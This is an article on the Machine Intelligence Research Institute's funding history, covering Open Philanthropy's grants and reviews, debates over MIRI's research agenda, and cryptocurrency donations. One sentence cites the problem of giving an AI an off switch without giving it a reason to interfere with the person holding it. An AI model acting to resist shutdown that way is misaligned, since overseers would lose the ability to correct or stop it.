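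Open Philanthropy's staff thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They turned down the largest figure mainly because of their doubts about Agent Foundations. They chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, because it would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It was close to what they expected to offer good academic researchers in the field, though not the very best ones. They said MIRI's research alone was worth less than such academics' work, but that its other contributions made up much of the difference.

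Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it was uncertain about the research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy could not easily find people clearly qualified to say MIRI was wrong. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. The research might also improve. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, and it considered logical induction more impressive than its older results.

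Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to reward MIRI's earlier work. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for drawing attention to the alignment problem, which it had written about in depth as early as 2001. MIRI had also inspired other researchers and given substantial early support to two groups that Open Philanthropy funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Open Philanthropy also counted the grant partly as payment for the time of MIRI's senior staff, who had put several times the usual effort into the review.

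MIRI's pessimism also counted in its favor. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI assigned "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and was pessimistic about how hard general safety measures would be to build. It thought it was useful for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and that MIRI might be especially good at this. Open Philanthropy valued the pessimism as a source of intellectual diversity, but did not say that it shared MIRI's view of the odds. Many of its other reasons for the grant were unrelated to how likely a catastrophe was.

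Open Philanthropy criticized MIRI for often communicating in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behavior by MIRI staff, without giving examples, and thought more harm of this kind was possible. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and, except for Taylor, almost no hands-on experience with machine learning.

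Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, so that MIRI could plan ahead. To keep funding MIRI after a deeper reassessment in two years, it would probably need a clearer case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the papers were sent to reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how the reviewers would react. Soares gave a probability for each outcome, warning that he had not thought hard about the numbers. Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, includes these forecasts. The table shows the ones for the outside reviewers.

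| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise from the one outside reviewer |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both outside reviewers unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers negative |

Soares correctly predicted a cool reception for the two papers on logical uncertainty, and he anticipated the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications. But he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, the clear success of the review, only a 10 percent chance of a good result. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did, after which Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and Taylor published clarifications to fill the gaps.

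MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but said it saw no compelling alternative to the ways it was already measuring progress. A funder can't give much weight to such a prediction, because a group doing poor research could make it too.

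Before the review, Yudkowsky explained why good safety research might look unimpressive. He thought most progress at this stage came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. One of his examples was how to give an AI an off switch without giving it a reason to interfere with the person holding it. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to be so simple at their core that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." In his view, complicated proofs were often a sign that MIRI was still confused.

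Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in how the simplest method for respecting logic didn't fit with the simplest method for learning from patterns. Trying to combine them had led Garrabrant and his colleagues to logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI (2017) called this its biggest news of 2016. Soares defended the explosive running time by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal learning described methods that no computer could carry out, so he considered even an extremely slow algorithm progress.

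Soares also tried to identify his underlying disagreement with the advisors. They agreed that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. But Soares thought it would be much harder to make such a system safe than the advisors did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. His pessimism was therefore one of MIRI's reasons for choosing this research, and a funder who did not share it had less reason to pay for the work.

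The choice of papers caused another argument. In comments under MIRI's autumn fundraising appeal on the EA Forum, Soares said MIRI had sent the results it considered most important, including a solution to a game theory problem that he thought would impress outsiders more. Open Philanthropy left that paper out because the paper did not meet its other criteria. Soares called the outcome an honest miscommunication. He also blamed himself for explaining MIRI's thinking badly to Dewey, whose notes midway through the process contained many misunderstandings.

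Gregory Lewis, a critic in the same discussion, found this unconvincing. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair given how the papers had been selected, but he could hardly imagine MIRI getting a more sympathetic hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. If even Dewey could not see the value of the work, Lewis thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI was not doing much good research. He said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares considered the skepticism reasonable and said that cautious donors were right to wait for clearer results.

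### The autumn 2016 fundraiser

MIRI opened its annual appeal on September 16, ten days after announcing the grant, and hoped to raise at least $750,000 by the end of October. It told donors the grant was not a full endorsement and described its disagreements with Open Philanthropy. It also said a few regular donors were giving less than usual that year.

With four days left, the appeal had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was 35 to 60 percent of what he would have expected from past drives. He worried that donors might think Open Philanthropy would now take care of MIRI, or that they had read its decision as a hint to give less. Lewis suggested that a mixed review from a large, respected funder had made donors less enthusiastic, or that they were waiting to see whether others would fill the gap.

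Donations then picked up sharply. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reported $589,316 from 247 donors, still about $160,000 below the target. MIRI's best guess was that more people than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. MIRI (2016) reported on December 22 that gifts in November and December had made up the shortfall, which fits that guess. Dewey and Beckstead had also listed MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors that year, so anyone who read the grant as a signal not to donate had misunderstood them.

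The grant may still have discouraged some giving. MIRI had expected at least $1.6 million in 2016 from sources other than Open Philanthropy, and Soares counted $1.02 million shortly before the appeal closed. The late donations and the money that covered the shortfall would bring this to roughly $1.4 million by December 22, about $200,000 less than MIRI's minimum, though gifts in the last days of the year could have narrowed the gap. Even if the grant caused the entire gap, it left MIRI with more money overall, about $1.9 million including the grant, compared with $1.6 million in 2015.

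MIRI published no evidence that the grant caused the shortfall. The 2015 total is also a poor guide to what donors would have given in autumn 2016 without the grant, because MIRI ran two fundraising drives in 2015 and only one in 2016. The 2016 drive raised only 7 percent less than the record summer drive of 2015.

### Dewey's 2017 assessment

Open Philanthropy had left the details of its technical judgment for later. Dewey (2017) gave his own view on the EA Forum in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He warned that colleagues, advisors and MIRI's staff had disagreed with parts of it, and that some of it was very likely mistaken.

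Dewey reconstructed MIRI's argument as follows. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first. Dewey found this version more persuasive than the detailed alternatives that he and others had spent over 100 hours trying to write. He agreed that existing theories were inadequate and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have good grounds for confidence in it.

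He doubted, however, that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the AI people were going to build. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real system. The best-known such description, AIXI, specifies an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them, but he considered that much weaker support. He also thought truly promising research would have won more strong advocates among AI researchers by then. Given these doubts, he put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20 percent, assuming little other safety research took place.

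Other safety research lowered Dewey's estimate to about 10 percent. He instead favored training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach that drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. The AI could then reach a seriously harmful decision only through a chain of steps that humans had endorsed. It could also check with people in unfamiliar situations. The approach suited existing machine learning, and Dewey thought it was more likely to handle problems nobody had foreseen.

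A 10 percent chance was still enough for Dewey to want to fund some of the work, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it and he respected MIRI's staff too much to assume they were wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the research was more useful than it seemed, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand.

Soares replied that this was a decent summary, but that he did not expect every serious flaw in an advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He thought the most likely result was that the system would not work. Another likely result was that it would be so obviously unsafe that its makers would know not to use it. He feared early design choices that would be hard to undo, and compared them to a small decision about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security holes decades later. MIRI worked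 on the foundations because it expected that work to help with many kinds of failure at once.

Other readers questioned whether Dewey had compared the two approaches fairly. One suspected that Christiano's looked better only because fewer people had tried to find problems with it. Christiano answered that his ideas were also more concrete, which made them easier to criticize, and that many of the problems in his approach would eventually appear in MIRI's too. Another reader thought MIRI's methods would look more attractive if AI advanced so suddenly that people had only one chance to get it right, whereas gradual progress would let people test systems and correct mistakes. Dewey was not persuaded that MIRI's approach was more principled, and worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance could increase the risk.

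One reader also objected to the choice of advisors. All four had backgrounds in machine learning or favored safety approaches that relied on it, and two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Yet when Open Philanthropy investigated a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have used comparable advisors inclined to be critical. A respondent who thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea conceded that the public explanation for it did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. He added that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had first pursued MIRI's approach before moving toward machine learning.

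Another commenter asked why MIRI was getting so little when Good Ventures had so much money and so few good opportunities in AI safety. His possible explanations were fear of steering researchers in unproductive directions, concern about bad publicity, and internal politics. Dewey's post partly supports the first, since he thought MIRI's research was less useful than other safety work for drawing new people into the field.

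The argument over the research continued for years, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still described this research as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's opinion changed sooner. In the autumn of 2016, Lewis bet Carl Shulman, another effective altruist, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not take a more favorable view of MIRI's research. Lewis lost the bet in 2017, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a larger grant. Shulman, who as the winner could choose where the money went, gave it to MIRI.

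## The larger grants of 2017 to 2020 and why they stopped

Open Philanthropy recommended three more general support grants to MIRI between October 2017 and February 2020. Together with the $500,000 grant from 2016, they totaled $14.6 million. The February 2020 grant was fifteen times the size of the 2016 grant, and it seems to have been the last. Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI appears to have published an explanation of why the grants stopped.

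| Award | Amount | Term | Main reason Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Credit for MIRI's past work, despite doubts about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One expert's praise for logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's averaged votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's averaged votes |

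The total excludes two smaller awards. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, mostly through stipends that would let them leave their jobs and retrain for three to six months. In 2020, Open Philanthropy sent $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

### The 2017 grant and logical induction

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support after one. It explained that a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but said that the researcher was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding by one of its close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with those credentials who was as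 excited about MIRI's research.

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors had published the method, logical induction, in September 2016. It treats beliefs about mathematics as prices in an imaginary market. For each claim, such as "the next uncomputed digit of pi is 7", the market offers a share that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. A program slowly works through proofs and settles the claims. If the market priced each of the ten possible digits at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $3 and later pay out only $1, so the market can avoid losing money only if the ten prices add up to about $1. If it still overpriced 7, a trader who noticed that 7 makes up about a tenth of the known digits could profit by selling shares in 7 for one digit after another, until the price fell to about 10 cents. Garrabrant and his co-authors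 required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement by simulating a growing list of traders and finding prices at which all of them together would gain almost nothing.

This requirement alone makes the algorithm follow the rules of logic and learn from patterns. Like the methods in MIRI's earlier papers on logical uncertainty, it is far too slow for practical use and guarantees good estimates only in the long run.

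Open Philanthropy had already seen the result in confidence during the 2016 review and still reached a skeptical verdict. The new factor in 2017 was an accomplished outsider's admiration for the work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not normally offer a lab so much money on that basis alone, and that its technical advisors' views on balance still left it skeptical. But it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the research was from other work on AI safety. By this reasoning, a funder can fund research it expects to fail if success would be important enough.

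Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant might suggest it endorsed MIRI's approach above all others. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, but by late 2017 it had funded several other groups. Neither reason depended on how likely MIRI thought a catastrophe was. However, Open Philanthropy said the review mattered more because of what Open Philanthropy already valued in MIRI, including its "distinctive perspectives", and MIRI's pessimism may have been one of those perspectives.

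According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend annually from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, because a group that relies so heavily on one source is in trouble if that source withdraws. It also made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more later, but only if MIRI had good uses for the money and could raise enough from others to keep Open Philanthropy's share within that limit.

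### The committee that set the later grants

MIRI (2019) announced the next grant as $2,112,500 over two years. Good Ventures paid more than that because Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. The money was for alignment research, a summer program for fellows, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Because the 2017 grant still had one payment left, the new grant raised Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.3 million in 2019, not counting the November addition.

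Open Philanthropy had also changed how it decided the size of its grants. Previously, a single program officer investigated a group and recommended an amount. For several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy now used a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes the procedure. Members read material from the organizations and met to discuss them, including how much more money each could use well. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees and whether to save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set each grant's size.

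The averaging could greatly affect grants to an organization as divisive as MIRI. Suppose three members wanted to give it $1 million, $2 million and $9 million. The average is $4 million, although two of the three wanted a much smaller grant. If the members had to agree on a figure, the two skeptics might keep it close to theirs. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgment and to preserve what it called a hits-based approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. It did not publish the votes, so it is unclear whether a few enthusiastic members raised MIRI's grants.

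Open Philanthropy said it was trying this because it had found it hard to decide how much to give each group. It also felt that it did not understand the groups' strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it provided. It warned that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated these groups more deeply than it had. Donors who gave to MIRI in 2019 because Open Philanthropy was giving more should have heeded that warning.

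In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a long account of a $500,000 grant, with reviews of individual papers. Its explanation of the 2020 grant is one short paragraph. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier accounts, and that the committee's combined judgments set the final figure. Committee members reviewed the page but did not write it. Because the figure was an average of several people's votes, it had no single argument behind it, so there may have been little more to publish.

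Because Open Philanthropy's explanation was short, outsiders can learn less about its thinking from its largest grant to MIRI than from the smaller ones. The short explanation was not a sign that it was hiding its dealings with MIRI, since it used almost the same words for two grants totaling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. Its official view was still that of 2017, when it doubted MIRI's research but thought the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

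### The 2020 grant and Ben Delo

The new grant, together with about $1.06 million still due from 2019, gave MIRI an average of $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021. MIRI expected this to cover roughly 60 percent of its budget, which implies planned spending of about $7.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy had therefore exceeded its usual limit, which its short explanation of the grant did not mention.

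Most of the increase since 2017 reflected MIRI's plans to spend more. Its expected yearly budget had nearly tripled from a conservative 2017 estimate of $2.5 million as it tried to expand its research team, while the share that Open Philanthropy covered rose only from half to roughly 60 percent. Other institutions gave much less. MIRI announced $300,000, half of what it had expected, from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. Another $100,000 came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant fund associated with effective altruism.

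MIRI at first credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) had announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would initially provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute to work meant to improve humanity's long-term future, including reducing risks from AI and preventing pandemics. Delo had recently signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their fortunes. His advisors at Effective Giving UK, later called Longview Philanthropy, had helped arrange the partnership.

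After prosecutors brought charges against Delo, Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan. In an update to the announcement, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had never received any money from Delo, although it had already told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants. All of the grant money had come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. MIRI also added a correction, saying that the size of its grant had not changed.

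The episode left a discrepancy in the public records. Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures still lists it as $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less. The couple may have paid the difference through another account, or Good Ventures may never have updated its page. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation, the larger figure is the correct one for the couple's support, and none of the grant should count as a cryptocurrency donation.

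### The lapse after 2021

The 2020 grant was meant to last two years. A 2025 list of awards related to the Good Ventures grant of 2019 includes none for MIRI after 2020. The list omits the 2016 grant, so it is incomplete and can't rule out a small later award. But Open Philanthropy's renewals had been large and public, and there is no sign of another.

Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022, two years to the month after the committee's last grant to MIRI, and two internal teams took over its work. MIRI had said in 2019 that Open Philanthropy planned to use the committee to decide any future grants. The timing could be a coincidence, but the change ended the system of averaging under which MIRI had received its largest grants. To get a renewal, MIRI would have needed support from people working under different rules.

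MIRI's research had also changed. It began cutting back its technical work in late 2020, less than a year into a grant that was mainly for research. According to Duncan Sabien, its ambitious push of 2020 and 2021 came to essentially nothing. The 2017 increase had followed praise for a published paper, but by 2022 MIRI had kept most of its new research private for several years, so outside experts had less to praise. The secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the committee increased its support twice after MIRI announced the policy in 2018.

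Open Philanthropy's longstanding doubts about the research are a less satisfying explanation on their own. It had expressed them when it gave $500,000 and again when it gave $3.75 million, and it referred readers to the same pros and cons when it gave $7.7 million. Something else must have changed to make the doubts decisive. The most likely change is that MIRI itself had lost confidence in its research plans, which would have made it harder for a supporter inside Open Philanthropy to argue that the work might still be extremely valuable.

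MIRI may also not have needed a renewal, since gifts from other donors in 2020 and 2021 had filled its reserves. It is unclear whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy for more money in the years that followed. Open Philanthropy's committee had considered how much more money each group could use, and by that criterion MIRI was a weak candidate in early 2022. This explanation is less convincing for later years, because MIRI asked the public for $6 million in December 2025 (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

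These changes all came before MIRI turned to public advocacy in 2023, so the end of the 2020 grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy punished MIRI for raising the alarm. It is harder to explain why Open Philanthropy did not fund MIRI again once MIRI had a new strategy and, eventually, needed money.

### Habryka's account of Open Philanthropy

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a 2024 discussion on the forum that MIRI could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy, and that the same was true of nearly every organization he had been excited about. His list included the Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford), Lightcone (Habryka's own organization), and the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy had once funded.

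Habryka thought Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would never embarrass it. They had to show what it considered good judgment in public, avoid strange or controversial statements, and do nothing that might strain Moskovitz's relationships. He believed Open Philanthropy would never state these conditions, because stating them would be embarrassing too, but would gradually reduce or end funding for groups that didn't work them out and comply. Habryka warned that he was speculating about behavior that people had reasons to disguise, but said he was quite confident about the general trend.

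An unstated rule is hard to prove or disprove, and Habryka had a stake in the question because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for much of Lightcone's work. But he had also recommended grants for another funder and knew many of the people involved. He gave examples that others could dispute, and partly withdrew some of them, conceding that the researcher Carl Shulman could probably still get money.

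Habryka's list suggests that the supposed rule was not aimed at pessimists in particular. He thought Yudkowsky would be unable to get funding, along with Garrabrant, whose work on logical induction had helped win the 2017 grant. But he said the same of Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued against Yudkowsky's forecasts for years, and Brian Tomasik, known for writing about the suffering of wild animals and other neglected minds. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but all of them have defended ideas that many people find odd, which fits Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy had become wary of strange or controversial views.

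Another commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy worried too much about its reputation, and said it had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risks to policymakers in plain terms. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy would probably reply that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do serious harm. The commenter named none of the projects and believed the interference had become less severe over time. If the claim is accurate, a group that wanted to warn politicians bluntly would have had trouble getting Open Philanthropy's support, though not necessarily because of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was.

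The same participant suggested that the disagreement might also be sincere. Open Philanthropy staff seemed to think that advanced AI could develop in many ways and that nobody knew how hard it would be to make safe. Someone with that view would want many capable people working on the problem and, even without any concern for reputation, would see less reason to fund an organization that had already concluded that current approaches would fail.

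Several people disputed parts of Habryka's account:

- One pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he was describing Open Philanthropy as it had since become.
- Another doubted that it had blacklisted anyone. Open Philanthropy had only two staff members making technical AI safety grants, and might simply have been funding few groups of any kind. Habryka agreed that this part of its giving was limited, but thought it still came to about $50 million a year.
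- An AI researcher said that many of the field's early figures no longer needed grants because they worked for AI companies or governments. MIRI was not in that position, but the point weakened Habryka's broader claim that Open Philanthropy was driving out the people who had built the field.

One commenter wondered whether the change had followed Holden Karnofsky's departure. The commenter considered Karnofsky the organization's most politically skilled leader and thought that without him it might have returned to the caution usual among foundations. The organization also lost someone who had been willing to fund MIRI's work while criticizing it severely.

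The dates make it hard to explain the original lapse with Habryka's account. A participant placed the main change in 2023 and 2024, and attributed it partly to the collapse of FTX and partly to Moskovitz's preferences. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly, but the term of MIRI's last grant had ended by early 2022. Concern for reputation could help explain why Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nothing during MIRI's public campaign, but there is little evidence that this concern ended the earlier support.

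Pessimism was also acceptable to at least some of Open Philanthropy's staff. One employee who worked on AI policy wrote on the EA Forum that, by their own reasoning, building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. The employee was less certain after considering other experts' views, but thought that people who expected disaster should say so loudly and repeatedly. This was a personal opinion and did not commit Open Philanthropy to funding anyone. Employees could only recommend grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to pay them.

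### What Good Ventures said

For years Good Ventures had almost always accepted Open Philanthropy's recommendations, according to Habryka. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of smaller areas within its main programs, and by default would not enter new ones in the near future. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. Good Ventures said it had stretched itself too thin and wanted its leaders to concentrate on strategies they believed in and had time to engage with. It emphasized that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

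The announcement did not name MIRI or any other grantee. MIRI was very unlikely to be losing a current grant, since its last one should have run out more than two years earlier. Readers on the EA Forum identified some of the affected areas as the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures was not leaving AI safety.

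Moskovitz answered questions about the decision in the forum's comments, where he objected to critics who described his concern as only public relations. He wrote that controversial grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He felt responsible for what he funded, and no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He had first tried to separate the grants he liked from those he didn't, but he could not predict well enough how they would turn out, and he did not fully trust Open Philanthropy to do it for him.

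Moskovitz was particularly uncomfortable with the rationalist community, the network of people around LessWrong. Its members pride themselves on judging an idea separately from its associations, and he thought this habit made room for people with fringe opinions. He said he could not control which norms the effective altruism community chose, but could control whether he paid to spread them. MIRI is closely tied to the rationalists, so his remarks are the best public evidence that reputation or personal discomfort could have counted against it. But he did not mention MIRI's forecasts among his objections, and he said Good Ventures would continue to fund many unusual things.

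Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's past support for unusual groups, including MIRI, had helped attract other major donors such as Jaan Tallinn. He thought withdrawing that support would make serious people less willing to join the effort. Moskovitz also wanted more donors, partly so that others could pay for projects he did not want to defend. He regretted that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged people from finding such donors.

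On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had relaxed some of its limits. Good Ventures was now open to funding research on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and some research on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a major change, because it was increasingly working with other donors, and it did not mention MIRI. Within months, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in his own name, more than any of the four grants Open Philanthropy had recommended. By then he was willing to support MIRI publicly, whatever had kept him from funding it through Good Ventures.

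## Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and the market booms behind them

Cryptocurrency holders gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy did. Their largest gifts from 2013 to 2021 add up to about $24 million, compared with Open Philanthropy's $14.6 million in general support. More than four-fifths of the $24 million came from two gifts that MIRI announced together in May 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom.

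A cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers tracks without a bank. Bitcoin is the best known. Others include ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and XRP, which is used in the Ripple payment system. Their prices can multiply or collapse within a year. Under US tax law, someone who gives a charity coins held for more than a year can usually deduct the coins' full market value and never pays tax on the gain, so a boom is a good time to donate.

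| Date | Donor | Form of gift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2013–14 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Three poker players | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| 2018 | Second anonymous Ethereum investor | Unclear | $1.02 million |
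| 2021 | Anonymous investor, probably the 2018 donor | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |

### McCaleb's XRP

Jed McCaleb created Ripple and founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange. In late 2013 MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, asked him for advice about accepting donations in XRP, and McCaleb answered that he was already considering one. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb liked MIRI's research, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. XRP was trading at about two cents, so the $500,000 gift must have been roughly 26 million coins.

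MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) valued McCaleb's gift at $525,000, a third of MIRI's contributions for its 2013 fundraising year (March to February). The gift therefore probably explains much of the growth in MIRI's income after Karnofsky's critique, which could otherwise suggest that many donors had confidence in MIRI.

The market had already been rising, and *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* reminded supporters that bitcoin and XRP had both "recently jumped in value". After McCaleb's gift, MIRI had more XRP than it thought sensible to hold, so it offered to sell some to its supporters (MIRI, 2014). It also converted some to dollars and bitcoin, and kept a large part as an investment. By late March 2014 it had sold roughly a quarter of the coins for about $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb donated it.

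McCaleb later explained his support in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for one of MIRI's fundraisers. He expected human-level AI to arrive sooner than most people imagined, and thought it could change the world for better or worse depending on how people used it. He valued MIRI's work on reliable systems and its freedom from pressure to make a profit. Nothing in the post suggests he thought catastrophe was likely.

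### The 2017 boom

Ether rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to $400 in June, according to the NZ Herald. In May an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, which MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) as its largest gift to date.

MIRI's appeal that December raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target, and 66 percent of the money came in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave $763,970 in ether near the end of the appeal. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) also lists $367,575 from Christian Calderon and $59,251 from Marius van Voorden, whom the *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes as bitcoin investors. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith and Tom and Martin Crowley, matched other people's donations with bitcoin. Together these gifts made up about nine-tenths of the cryptocurrency MIRI received in the appeal.

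Some of these donors gave only during the boom. Calderon's lifetime total on MIRI's list of contributors is within a dollar of what he gave that December.

For 2017 as a whole, cryptocurrency supplied about 42 percent of the $5.8 million that MIRI raised. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) called the year an outlier and credited donors who had done well in the "crypto boom". But without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, roughly 50 percent more than in 2016. Open Philanthropy's larger grant accounts for some of that increase. MIRI also had 38 percent more donors than the year before, so its support was growing among people without cryptocurrency.

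### When prices fell

Ether lost about four-fifths of its value in 2018, falling from roughly $773 to $141, according to Official Data's *Ethereum price*. MIRI's next year-end appeal raised $951,817, 38 percent of the previous total. The number of donors fell only from 358 to 348, and MIRI kept most of its ordinary support, but it lost nearly all of the very large gifts. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that cryptocurrency holders provided about 6 percent of the money.

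Over all of 2018, cryptocurrency gifts fell by $1.2 million, to 23 percent of contributions. The largest gift that year was $1.02 million from a donor in Canada whom MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) calls "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". If MIRI counted this as a cryptocurrency gift, this donor gave almost all of that 23 percent.

Ether was still only about $131 at the end of 2019. MIRI's appeal that December raised $601,120 of its $1 million target, and *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* says that some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for better ether prices. MIRI's other explanations were that some donors disliked its policy of keeping research private, that others said they could no longer judge its work, and that changes to US tax law had affected when people gave. MIRI also thought bad luck might have played a part, since one to four large donors usually had a strong effect on an appeal's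 result, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.

The Tor Project, a nonprofit that makes anonymous web browsing software, had the same problem that winter. Its staff agreed that bitcoin's lower price had reduced donations to its year-end campaign, which raised $33,000 in cryptocurrency. Tor doesn't work on AI risk, so MIRI's message need not be the reason its cryptocurrency gifts fell.

### The gifts of May 2021

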